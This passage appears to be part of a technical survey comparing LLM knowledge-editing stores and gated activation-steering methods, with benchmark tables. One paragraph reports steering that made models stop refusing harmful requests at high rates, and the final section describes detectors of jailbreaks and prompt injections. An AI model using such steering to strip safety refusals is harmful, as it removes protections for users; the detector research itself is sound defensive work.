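Researchers call each correction an edit. A typical benchmark supplies the prompt to be corrected, the desired answer, a rephrased prompt and an unrelated prompt. Fang and colleagues define the usual three measures as follows:

- Reliability is the share of answer tokens that the edited model gets right on the original prompts.
- Generalisation is the same share on the rephrased prompts.
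- Locality is the share of output tokens on unrelated prompts that are the same before and after editing.

Locality compares the model with its former self, so a wrong answer that stays wrong counts as a success.

Overall scores can mislead. A system that recognises only the exact prompts it has stored scores 1 for reliability, 0 for generalisation and 1 for locality. Its overall score is 0.67 with the arithmetic mean, which Rizwan and colleagues use, but 0 with the geometric mean, which Fang and colleagues use.

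*WISE* (2024) calls the difficulty of achieving all three at once an "impossible triangle". In a store with radii, a small radius misses rephrasings, while one large enough to catch them also catches unrelated prompts and can change their answers.

### GRACE's original results

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on long series of real mistakes by three small models. After making all the edits, they measured each model's performance on the edits and on its original test data.

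| Model and task | Edits | Edited data, before and after | Original test data, before and after | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (60 million parameters), factual questions, word overlap with the right answer | 1,000 | 0.31, 0.96 | 0.72, 0.69 | 137 |
| BERT (110 million), topics of Supreme Court cases, accuracy | 381 | 0.55, 0.82 | 0.99, 0.81 | 252 |
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion), false sentences in biographies, perplexity (lower is better) | 1,392 | 132.7, 7.14 | 15.98, 15.84 | 1,341 |

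The usual alternative, fine-tuning the model on each mistake, did more damage. In the factual question task, it scored 0.82 on the edits and 0.56 on the original test data. Periodic retraining on all past edits raised the edit score to 0.99 but lowered the original test score to 0.27. GRACE had the best balance on all three tasks, although the court classifier still lost 18 points on its original data.

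The 1,000 factual edits were five rephrasings of each of 200 questions, so GRACE's 137 keys are weaker evidence of generalisation than they would be for 1,000 different questions. GRACE could widen a key's radius each time another version of a question arrived. One key, for example, covered five ways of asking in which war Carlos W. Colby fought.

Hartvigsen and colleagues also tested held-out rephrasings. They took 1,000 questions with ten rephrasings each, used half of the rephrasings as possible edits and tested on the rest. A larger starting radius improved answers to the held-out rephrasings but worsened answers on the original test data, as the trade-off predicts. In a run of 1,000 edits with a starting radius of 0.1, 60% of the held-out questions eventually fell within some key's radius, but the store needed 547 keys. Here too, the store often contained other versions of the question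 being tested.

### One prompt per fact

The results change when the store holds only one version of each question. Fang and colleagues tested this on zsRE, the set of factual questions Hartvigsen and colleagues used. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B. WISE trains its edits into a copy of one layer's weights and routes selected inputs through the copy, while AlphaEdit changes the model's own weights in directions chosen to preserve other knowledge.

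| System | Edits | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| WISE | 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| HoReN | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| HoReN | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

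GRACE's generalisation stayed between 0.01 and 0.06 on all six models in these comparisons. It was as poor with 100 edits as with 10,000, so crowding in the store cannot be the main cause. The table also shows the advantage of separate entries, since GRACE kept nearly every correction after 10,000 edits, while the same number of edits to shared weights ruined the AlphaEdit model. That advantage was smaller on two larger models of 20 and 32 billion parameters, where GRACE's reliability was only about 0.6 and 0.4.

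Rizwan and colleagues found a trade-off on zsRE between applying corrections to rephrased questions and leaving unrelated answers unchanged (locality). With T5-small, GRACE scored 0.993 on rephrasings but only 0.73 on locality. With GPT2-XL, it scored 0.010 on rephrasings and 1.00 on locality. MELO, which uses a similar lookup but stores small weight updates as its values, scored 1.00 on rephrasings with GPT2-XL but 0.004 on locality, so its corrections changed almost every unrelated answer.

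Better tuning can't fully solve this, because a prompt about a different subject is sometimes closer to the stored edit than a rephrasing of it is. Rizwan and colleagues give the example of an edit stored for "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". The edit should also apply to "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" but not to "The twin city of Portsmouth is", yet the Portsmouth prompt shares more of the wording and often lies nearer. When it does, any radius that includes the rephrasing also includes the Portsmouth prompt.

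They measured how often an unrelated prompt is closer to an edit than a rephrasing of the edit is, using CounterFact, a benchmark of invented facts whose unrelated prompts closely resemble the edits. In the second layer, this happened in 46% of cases for T5-small, 10% for GPT2-XL and 11% for Llama-2-7B. The share rose in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues found that paraphrases can still be close neighbours in those layers when the sentences come from a general collection. The difficulty on CounterFact comes from prompts that differ from an edit by a single name.

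### Learning a better key

PENME, Rizwan and colleagues' system, passes each activation through a small two-layer network before storing it or searching with it. They train the network to place rephrasings close to their edit, and to keep other edits and similar-looking but unrelated prompts at least a set distance away. Each key gets its own radius, which is the distance to its farthest known rephrasing plus a small margin τ.

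The training reduced the share of cases in which the unrelated prompt was closer from 46% to 6.4% for T5-small and from 11% to zero for Llama-2-7B. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B, PENME scored 0.906 on rephrasings and 0.869 on locality, compared with 0.002 and 0.997 for GRACE. Raising τ still improved generalisation and reduced locality, but both scores could now be high at once.

PENME needs rephrasings and similar-looking unrelated prompts for training, whereas GRACE needs only the mistake and the right answer. Rizwan and colleagues therefore tried training the network on 2,000 other CounterFact facts and leaving it unchanged as new edits arrived. It scored 0.818 on rephrasings and 0.871 on locality for new CounterFact edits. The learned boundary carried over only partly to zsRE, which has a different kind of question. There the network scored 0.792 and 0.716, compared with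 0.966 and 0.987 for one trained on the zsRE edits themselves.

*BalancEdit* (2025) also sets a separate radius for each edit, in models that take images as well as text.

### Changing the matching rule

HoReN keeps GRACE's basic design but changes how it finds a match. It averages the activations of the last 60% of the prompt's tokens, scales the result to length 1 and compares it with the keys by cosine similarity. Before choosing a key, it moves the query a little towards the stored keys that it most resembles. This step comes from Hopfield networks, a model of memory that recovers a stored pattern from an imperfect copy:

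wᵢ = exp(20 q·kᵢ) ÷ [exp(20 q·k₁) + … + exp(20 q·kₙ)]

q′ = 0.9 q + 0.1 × (the weighted average of the keys, scaled to length 1)

HoReN scales q′ back to length 1 and accepts the nearest key if its cosine similarity to q′ exceeds a threshold, which is 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B. When two nearby edits have different answers, HoReN stores both without shrinking anything.

Fang and colleagues added these changes one at a time, with 1,000 edits. A version of GRACE that averaged tokens in the same way scored 0.07 for generalisation. Ignoring the length of the vectors raised the score to 0.33, and adding the Hopfield step raised it to 0.93. Locality stayed at 0.99 or above throughout.

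The size of the last improvement is hard to explain from the formula. If nearly all the weight falls on one key, a query whose cosine with that key is 0.82 moves to about 0.85. The step then has much the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.82. Fang and colleagues held the threshold fixed, so their comparison doesn't show whether a lower threshold alone would have worked as well.

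Repeating the step is harmful. Fang and colleagues prove that repeating the standard version, which omits the 0.9 and 0.1 weighting, eventually draws every query to a weighted average of the stored keys, even if the query is unrelated to them. In their experiments, locality fell to about 0.07 after eight steps.

With a single step, HoReN handled 50,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B with reliability above 0.99 and generalisation above 0.91, while locality fell from 1.00 to 0.89. It did worse on WikiBigEdit, where the prompts whose answers should stay the same share subjects with the edits. After 1,000 WikiBigEdit edits, generalisation was 0.75 and locality was 0.65. *ALOE* (2026) addresses this kind of error by training its matching rule to score true rephrasings above questions that ask something else about the same subject.

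Keeping every edit separate also takes up space, and searching the stored edits takes time. HoReN's values add about 4.1 million numbers per 1,000 edits, and its keys roughly double that. *LadderEdit* (2026) compresses each edit and checks, when adding it, that the compressed version still meets the same standards of reliability, generalisation and locality. With 1,000 edits, a query took about 100 milliseconds with HoReN or GRACE, compared with 30 with AlphaEdit, which has no store to search. Hartvigsen and colleagues had measured a slowdown of only 32% on T5 with about 4,500 entries.

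### SERAC: corrections stored as text

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, which stores each correction as text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". A scope classifier, trained on examples of inputs that a correction should and should not affect, estimates the probability that each stored correction applies to a new question. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second and often smaller language model reads that correction together with the question and answers in place of the main model. Otherwise the main model answers.

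SERAC's classifier usually compares vectors, so SERAC, like GRACE, searches for a nearest neighbour. SERAC's vectors come from a separate model trained to judge whether a correction applies, while GRACE relies on distances that the main model learned for other purposes.

Mitchell and colleagues compared SERAC with a simple activation store that returns a saved answer whenever a query's activation falls within a fixed distance of a stored one. Each test applied ten edits at once.

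| Test | Lookup: edits correct | Lookup: unrelated answers changed | SERAC: edits correct | SERAC: unrelated answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased questions | 94.4% | 5.1% | 98.6% | 0.9% |
| Harder questions | 51.5% | 13.2% | 91.3% | 2.8% |
| Fact-checking | 56.5% | 1% | 87.7% | 5.1% |

Some of the harder questions have a different answer from the stored one. For example, one correction lists the USS Lawrence as a "Gearing-class destroyer", and the test question is whether it was a Paulding-class destroyer. The right answer is "false". A lookup that returns the stored answer gets this wrong even when it finds the right entry, but SERAC's second model can infer the right answer from the correction.

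Most of SERAC's mistakes were in deciding whether a correction applied. On the harder questions that a correction should affect, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time and the second model 98.7%. A slower classifier that reads both texts together raised overall success to 98.3%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that it helps most in distinguishing details such as 105,000 deaths from 111,000, which a single vector may not preserve.

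SERAC has not always done as well in later tests. Its original experiments went up to 75 edits, but with 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B, Rizwan and colleagues measured 0.651 on rephrasings and only 0.372 on locality. Even a trained classifier can evidently fail to exclude unrelated prompts that look very similar to the edits.

### What the benchmarks leave out

In ordinary use, most inputs are unrelated to any stored correction. HoReN's locality of 0.96 after 10,000 edits means that about 4% of its output on unrelated prompts changed. If the same share of answers changed in use, and one question in a hundred concerned a correction, the system would alter about four unrelated answers for each one it could fix. The actual share would depend on how closely real questions resemble the edits, and the unrelated questions in zsRE are easy to tell apart from the edits.

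Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, found a related gap in the questions about edited facts. Singh built INLAY, a store that uses a separate sentence encoder to match questions and raises the probability of the saved answer's tokens. For each of 1,689 questions from three datasets, Singh tried every available action: repeating the saved answer, reasoning from retrieved text, and leaving the question to the model. Leaving the question to the model was never the only action that worked, and a fixed rule that never did so scored the same as choosing the best action for each question. A system therefore gains nothing on these questions by recognising that no correction applies.

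Singh then removed the relevant entry for a random half of the questions. Leaving the question to the model became the only successful action for 52 of them, and a perfect chooser now beat the fixed rule by 4.2 percentage points. Deleting entries creates such cases artificially, so this margin may not reflect real use.

Most of the benchmarks also do not test what follows from a corrected fact. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that if a GRACE edit changes the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same. RippleEdits tests such consequences, and also whether other facts about the same subject stay unchanged when they should. In Singh's tests of 100 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, INLAY scored 0.29, a system that put the correction into the prompt as text scored 0.44, and the unedited model scored 0.15. Singh did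 not run GRACE on this test, but like INLAY, it replays a fixed correction, and a single vector rarely encodes a whole fact.

To answer questions that combine several facts, a system must also detect when nothing in its store is relevant. INLAY's first version broke such questions into steps and stopped whenever a step had no matching correction, although most steps involved facts that nobody had edited. It got 5% right, compared with 22.5% for answering in one go. When Singh let the model answer the unmatched steps from its own knowledge, the score rose to 47.5%.

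The benchmarks also measure long answers poorly. The reliability score compares only as many tokens as the target answer contains, so it misses anything the model generates afterwards. GRACE's biography test measured how probable the corrected sentences became, not whether the model would generate them. Fang and colleagues tested generated passages on the UnKE benchmark. HoReN's word-overlap score against the reference text fell from 0.58 with 10 edits to 0.40 with 500, and it scored 0.34 on questions about individual facts in the passages. Word overlap is a crude measure of accuracy because a passage can share most of its words with the reference and still get a name or date wrong.

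## Benchmarks of steering chosen or gated by stored examples

Adding the same steering vector to every input also alters inputs that needed no change, just as correcting a fact with a GRACE entry whose radius is too wide alters unrelated answers. Researchers have therefore built systems that compare each new activation with earlier examples before steering. Some reduce the examples to a single vector, some keep a few cluster centres, and some keep every example. Keeping every example has sometimes produced large gains, but no ranking of these approaches holds across models. Most of the comparisons also omit an obvious baseline, a linear classifier fitted to the same examples.

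### One condition vector

Lee and colleagues designed conditional activation steering (CAST) to make models refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. They collected 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction. For each prompt in both groups, they averaged the activations over all its tokens. They then subtracted the mean of the whole collection and took the direction along which the activations varied most, the first principal component, as the condition vector c. This vector summarises the contrast between the two groups rather than averaging the harmful examples.

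For a new prompt with activation h, CAST projects h onto c and takes the cosine between h and the projection. Apart from a squashing function that Lee and colleagues apply in practice, this works out as

similarity = |h · c| ÷ (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

A search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold, and which side of the threshold counts as harmful. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, a prompt counted as harmful if its similarity to the condition vector at layer 7 was below 0.048. When a prompt meets the condition, CAST adds a refusal vector while the model generates its answer.

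Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. Steering without a condition made the models refuse harmless prompts too. With the condition, refusals rose mainly where they should:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8%, 90.7% | 0.0%, 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1%, 86.2% | 5.2%, 6.0% |
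| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3%, 83.3% | 1.0%, 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, which had been trained to refuse, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones.

Extra training prompts soon stopped improving CAST. A single direction changes little once it has been computed from enough examples. CAST also had more trouble with categories whose prompts are close in meaning to those in other categories. When Lee and colleagues used it to restrict a model to one subject, by refusing every prompt that failed the condition, it worked better for hate speech than for legal questions, which are closer to the other categories.

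### K-CAST: a vote among stored arguments

Valentino and colleagues compared a summary of this kind with a full store. The task was to judge whether syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, were valid. They generated about 16,000 by filling standard logical forms with nouns from WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an apple is a fruit. Validity and plausibility varied independently, so some syllogisms were valid but implausible: "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions."

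The steering vector v is the average activation behind right answers minus the average behind wrong ones, computed from 2,400 training arguments. Adding v tended to improve accuracy on invalid arguments, while subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones. In effect, v shifted models between the answers "valid" and "invalid", although its construction should make it point towards correct reasoning. A fixed steering setting still helped most of the eight models, and raised Llama 3.2 1B from 58.2% to 73.6%, but no fixed setting helped Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 3B when they answered without worked examples in the prompt.

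For those two models, the system had to choose the direction of steering separately for each argument. K-CAST does this using stored activations, each labelled +1 (valid) or −1 (invalid). It adds up the labels of the k stored activations nearest to the new argument's activation h, takes the sign of the sum, ŷ, and replaces h with h − ŷαv, where α is a fixed strength.

If k were 5 and four of the neighbours were valid arguments, the labels would sum to 3, so ŷ would be +1 and the system would subtract αv. Valentino and colleagues do not state which k they used.

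They adapted CAST to make the same choice with two condition vectors, one for valid arguments and one for invalid ones. The sign of the steering depends on which vector h resembles more. They then tested both methods on 2,400 new arguments, measuring accuracy and the content effect, a measure of bias for which lower is better. The content effect is the average of the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible arguments and the accuracy gap between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility.

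| Model | Method | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | No steering | 77.8% | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CAST | 81.0% | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | K-CAST | 92.6% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | No steering | 85.3% | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | CAST | 85.9% | 4.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | K-CAST | 85.3% | 5.2 |

With 2,400 test items, chance could easily explain the differences in accuracy on Qwen, but not K-CAST's lead of nearly 12 points over CAST on Llama. So in at least one model, the individual examples held information that the condition vectors had lost. One likely reason is that a single vector for "valid" blends all 27 pairs of premise forms in the dataset, while a nearby stored argument may share the new argument's form and therefore its validity. This advantage would shrink if the new arguments took forms missing from the store.

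The result is weaker evidence about reasoning than it may seem. The neighbours vote on whether the argument is valid, which is the question the model has to answer, and the steering then pushes the model towards the winning answer. If the steering were strong enough to determine every answer, K-CAST's accuracy would equal the vote's. Valentino and colleagues do not compare K-CAST with a system that reports the vote directly, without steering. The experiment is best read as a comparison of two ways of detecting validity from activations.

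Valentino and colleagues could also have used a linear classifier as the gate. They had already trained such classifiers to detect validity in the same models, but used them only to choose layers. A linear classifier weights each coordinate by how well it separates the two labels, so it can succeed where a comparison with two summary vectors fails. Without this test, we cannot tell whether gating Llama requires stored examples or only a better-fitted boundary.

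### Dynamic Steering with Episodic Memory

K-CAST uses its store to choose between two directions. *Dynamic Steering With Episodic Memory For Large Language Models* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a store to supply the steering vector itself. Its system, DSEM, rewrites sentences in a desired style, such as turning an insult into a polite complaint. It learns from pairs of an original sentence x and its rewritten version y.

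For each pair, DSEM subtracts the activations of x from those of y at every layer to get a steering vector from the old style to the new. It then stores progressively longer openings of y as separate entries. If y has 12 tokens and the step is 4, the three entries hold the first 4, 8 and 12 tokens of y. Each entry also holds the text of x, an activation that represents x, and the steering vector, which is the same in all three.

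The search has two stages. First, DSEM ranks the stored originals twice, once by the cosine distance between activations and once by BM25, a standard measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight. It combines the two rankings with the formula

score = 1 ÷ (60 + rank by activation) + 1 ÷ (60 + rank by words)

and keeps the sentences with the highest scores. In the second stage, it looks through the stored openings of those sentences for the ones that best match what the model has written so far. This stage uses BM25 alone. DSEM averages the vectors of the best matches, steers the model for the next four tokens, and searches again.

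All openings of a given sentence share the same vector, so the second stage cannot find a vector made for a particular point in the text. It can only change how much each retrieved sentence counts in the average. Do and colleagues' pseudocode may weaken this stage further because it uses the matched openings only before the model has written anything, whereas they describe the opposite.

DSEM also hedges against poor matches by mixing the retrieved vector with a global one, the main direction of change across all the example pairs:

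v = (1 − δ) × v_retrieved + δ × v_global

δ = (mean distance − smallest distance) ÷ (largest distance − smallest distance)

The distances here are those of the retrieved sentences. If the query is itself in the store, δ is 0. Do and colleagues treat δ as a measure of uncertainty, but like kNN-LM's weights, it doesn't reflect how far the neighbours are from the query overall. Neighbours at distances of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20 give δ = 0.4, and so do neighbours at 0.70, 0.72 and 0.80, so a query far from everything in the store can score as no more uncertain than one with close matches. A single neighbour much closer than the rest raises δ. With one at 0.10 and four at 0.50, δ is 0.8, and the system relies mostly on the global vector. This is somewhat reasonable, because DSEM would otherwise give the good match the same weight as each of the four poor ones.

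Do and colleagues compared DSEM mainly with ICV, which steers every input with the global vector. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B. Classifiers judged whether each rewritten sentence was toxic or formal. One formality test used sentences about family relationships, and the other used sentences about music.

| System | Example pairs | Toxic (lower is better) | Formal, family | Formal, music |
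|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 39.0% | 39.8% | 40.6% |
| ICV | 10 | 24.9% | 50.3% | 66.8% |
| DSEM | 10 | 21.4% | 66.0% | 76.4% |
| ICV | 100 | 18.4% | 69.4% | 55.7% |
| DSEM | 100 | 15.7% | 85.0% | 83.6% |

Steering with either method produced most of the fall in toxicity. DSEM's lead over ICV was about three points, little more than chance could produce with 700 test sentences, although DSEM had the lower toxicity in seven of eight comparisons across four models. The gains in formality were much larger. On the family sentences with ten pairs, the mixture scored 66.0%, the retrieved vector alone 63.8%, and the global vector alone 50.3%, so most of the mixture's effect came from the stored vectors.

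It is harder to judge how much of that came from searching the store. Do and colleagues list nine neighbours as the setting for the toxicity test on this model, though elsewhere they mention five. With only ten pairs in the store, a vector built from nine neighbours would be close to an average of everything. The results with 100 pairs are better evidence that searching helps, but none of the experiments removes the word matching, so the contribution of comparing activations is unknown. The use of word matching makes DSEM closer than K-CAST to Neural Procedural Memory, which searches by text alone.

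A low toxicity score can also reflect meaningless text. With Gemma-2 9B and 100 pairs, ICV reached a toxicity of 5.7%, but many of its sentences had collapsed into strings such as "to to to to". DSEM scored 4.3% with far less repetition. When another language model judged rewrites in the style of Shakespeare, it preferred DSEM to ICV between 53% and 67% of the time, depending on the model. DSEM's store added little time compared with ICV. Gemma took 0.67 hours to process the toxicity test with either method and 0.20 hours without steering.

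### Between one average and a full store

Clustering is a compromise that lets a system keep a few cluster centres and discard the examples. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) cluster the activations of attention heads, the components of a layer that each gather a different kind of information from earlier tokens. They first pick the heads whose activations best distinguish good examples from bad ones, such as truthful answers from untruthful ones. For each head, they then group the good and bad activations separately, using the same number of clusters for both (two to six), and keep only the centres.

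IDEEA then pairs each bad centre with a good centre to steer towards. Three clusters of each kind can be paired in six ways, and IDEEA chooses the pairing whose three steering directions are most nearly parallel. At run time, it selects one of these directions by either of two rules. The "nearest-cluster" rule uses the direction belonging to the centre closest to the current activation. The "min-perp" rule uses the direction that deviates least from the activation's own, to disturb the activation's existing content as little as possible.

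Wang and colleagues tested six models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer, so they multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Averaged over the models, this score rose by 34.2% with min-perp and 28.5% with nearest-cluster. It rose by 16.2% with ITI, which steers the same kind of heads with a single average direction, and by 17.4% with SEA, which applies one fixed projection to every input.

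The best method varied by model, which the averages don't show. One of the two IDEEA rules came first on four of the six models, but SEA came first on Llama-2-7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On Llama-2-7B, SEA scored 0.873 and min-perp 0.785, so a method that ignores the input can beat one that adapts to it. Min-perp, the more successful IDEEA rule, compares directions and ignores how far away the centres are, so it is not a search for neighbours.

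Wang and colleagues argue that truthful answers form several groups, such as confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, and that steering along a single average direction can push a model's answer into the wrong group. On Llama-2-7B, refusals made up 36.5% of all answers without steering, 30.6% with ITI and 8.1% with min-perp. Although ITI reduced refusals, it raised the share of uninformative answers of all kinds from 37.0% to 45.1%, which is why its combined score fell.

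More freedom to adapt did not always help. Letting each input combine its nearest good centre with its nearest bad centre, even if the two were not paired, lowered the score on all six models, by an average of 0.033 compared with the nearest-cluster rule. Letting each head choose its own numbers of clusters lowered it by a further 0.041. The fixed pairing seems to protect the system from noise in individual clusters. A full store lacks this protection unless it averages over enough neighbours.

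Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Kernelized Activation Steering* (KAS), which keeps every example but lets all of them influence the result. Suppose that B is a set of activations from the desired behaviour and A a set from the undesired one. KAS gives an activation x the score

score(x) = average of s(x, b) over B − average of s(x, a) over A

where s measures similarity. One choice is the Gaussian, s(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² ÷ 2σ²), with σ set to the typical distance between examples. KAS then moves x a fixed distance in the direction that raises the score fastest. Each example in B pulls x towards itself, each example in A pushes it away, and nearby examples usually have more effect than distant ones. If s is a plain dot product, every x moves in the same direction, and KAS reduces to steering with the difference between two averages.

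A one-dimensional case shows how averages can lose information about the examples. Suppose the desired examples lie at −2 and 2 and the undesired ones average 0. The desired examples also average 0, so the difference between the averages is zero and ordinary steering does nothing. With σ = 1, the desired examples pull an activation at 0.5 towards 2 with a force of about 0.49 and towards −2 with a force of about 0.11, so their net pull is towards the nearer example. However, KAS rescales the total force to a fixed length, so an activation far from every example still moves the full distance even though the force on it is almost zero.

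Abdullaev and colleagues tested the range from one average to a full set on six behaviours, including sycophancy and making things up. A system prompt discouraged each behaviour, and they measured the probability the steered model assigned to the answer showing that behaviour. They also measured general ability on five standard tests with steering on. CHaRS is an earlier method that uses cluster centres.

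| Method | Kept from the examples | Gemma-2 9B: behaviour | Gemma-2 9B: general ability | Mistral 7B: behaviour | Mistral 7B: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | Nothing | 21.8 | 71.7 | 31.7 | 69.7 |
| Difference of averages | One vector | 80.5 | 59.0 | 66.3 | 58.8 |
| CHaRS | Cluster centres | 84.4 | 59.7 | 65.8 | 58.2 |
| KAS, Gaussian | All examples | 82.5 | 58.7 | 70.5 | 62.6 |
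| KAS, best of five similarity measures | All examples | 83.9 | 56.5 | 81.3 | 62.3 |

Clusters did best on Gemma, and the full set did best on Mistral. Each behaviour had only 50 test questions, so the gaps of a few points on Gemma mean little. The 15-point gain over the difference of averages on Mistral is more convincing, though part of it may come from choosing among five similarity measures.

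The effect of using fewer stored examples evidently depends on the task. In a second experiment, which steered models to stop refusing harmful requests, KAS succeeded on 96% of 100 test prompts with Qwen 2.5 7B, 86% with Gemma and 94% with Llama 3.1 8B. When Abdullaev and colleagues approximated the calculation with 64 examples drawn from the full set of 256, success fell to 22%, 55% and 3% respectively. On four of the six behaviours, though, the same approximation changed the results by no more than about three points, and on the other two it changed them little or improved them.

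Every method in the table reduced general ability by 7 to 15 points. None has a gate that can turn steering off for an input, so they steer questions about science and common sense as strongly as the questions they are meant for.

### Gates that learn a boundary

A learned gate can decide how hard to steer without keeping any examples. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) built one in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS) to reduce toxic language. They took 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones, averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens, and compressed the averages to five numbers. They then fitted a logistic regression at each layer, a linear classifier that outputs a probability between 0 and 1:

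g(h) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ · h + b)))

The vector θ and the number b are the only things the gate keeps. At run time it evaluates g for every token and blends the original activation with the steered one:

new h = (1 − g) × h + g × steered h

A token that looks harmless has g near 0 and stays almost unchanged. The gate works with any steering method, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tried it with several, including contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a difference of averages, and LinEAS, which learns how to rescale and shift each coordinate. The table shows the toxicity of the models' answers to prompts written to provoke it. Each method ran at the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering a general-knowledge score by more than 3%.

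| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |

The learned gate improved both steering methods on all three models, and CAA with DSAS beat CAST every time. On Gemma, CAST did worse than CAA without a gate. A gate that misses toxic text can remove much of the benefit of steering, but CAST also builds its steering vector differently, so the gate may not be the only cause of its worse result.

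These results will be hard for gates with a store to beat, because 64 sentences were enough and the gate adds very little computation. For each token and layer, the gate needs about as much arithmetic as comparing the activation with one stored example. K-CAST searches 2,400 examples, which takes roughly 2,400 times as much arithmetic, though still little compared with running the model. The main comparison includes no gate based on a neighbour vote, and K-CAST's experiment includes no logistic regression, so the two approaches have not been compared on the same task.

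If the DSAS classifier learns nothing useful, g stays near 0.5 and every input gets half-strength steering. If K-CAST's neighbours are uninformative, the vote picks a direction at random and pushes about half of the inputs the wrong way. The gate that Dalili and colleagues built from stored examples fails more like DSAS, since it weakens the steering when the examples offer little support.

A learned gate can be partly inspected. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used bananas as a stand-in for toxic content and coloured each token by its value of g. The gate responded most strongly where the text was about to mention bananas. An operator can therefore see which words triggered the steering, but not which training sentence was responsible.

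### Detecting harmful inputs by their neighbours

A gate can also work without steering, as a detector that blocks a prompt before the model answers. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) uses stored activations to detect jailbreaks, which are meant to get a harmful answer despite a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are meant to override the instructions of the application that uses the model. The attacks can be in text or in an image.

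SALLIE is a nearest-neighbour system that stores last-token activations from about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious inputs. For a new input, it finds the 3 to 11 nearest entries at each of several layers by cosine similarity and calculates the share that are malicious. It averages these shares across the layers and raises an alarm if the result reaches a threshold.

Azov and colleagues compared it with the K-nearest contrastive detector (RCS-KCD), which also uses stored benign and malicious examples. RCS-KCD first trains a projection at each layer that separates the two kinds of input. It then uses a single layer to compare the input's distances to its benign and malicious neighbours. Azov and colleagues tested both detectors with the same models and training data, and set both thresholds to allow at most one false alarm per thousand benign inputs in a validation set.

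The test set had about 1,550 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Balanced accuracy averages the share of attacks caught and the share of benign inputs let through, so a detector that flags everything scores 0.5. The RCS-KCD figures are averages over three training runs.

| Detector | Model | F1 | Balanced accuracy | False alarms, text | False alarms, images |
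|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE | Phi-3.5 | 0.87 | 0.875 | 0.5% | 11% |
| RCS-KCD | Phi-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.871 | 32% | 9% |
| SALLIE | Gemma-3 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 6% | 0% |
| RCS-KCD | Gemma-3 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 4% | 34% |
| SALLIE | SmolVLM2 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.2% | 0% |
| RCS-KCD | SmolVLM2 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 7% | 1% |

Which detector does better on Phi-3.5 depends on the measure. Because attacks outnumber benign inputs in the test set, a detector that flagged everything would still have an F1 of about 0.76. RCS-KCD had the higher F1 but flagged nearly a third of benign text, which would make it unusable in most products. SALLIE raised far fewer false alarms but missed 39% of the text jailbreaks and 32% of the text injections. Overall, training a projection gave no consistent advantage over comparing the model's own activations.

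Neither detector reliably stayed within the limit of one false alarm per thousand once the inputs changed. Performance also varied sharply by type of attack. On Gemma-3, SALLIE caught about 99% of the image injections from one benchmark and none of the 140 from another, while on Phi-3.5 it caught essentially all of both. More tuning sometimes lowered performance. For images on Phi-3.5, Azov and colleagues got an F1 of 0.99 by adjusting only the threshold, but 0.96 when they also tuned the layers, the compression and k for that model.

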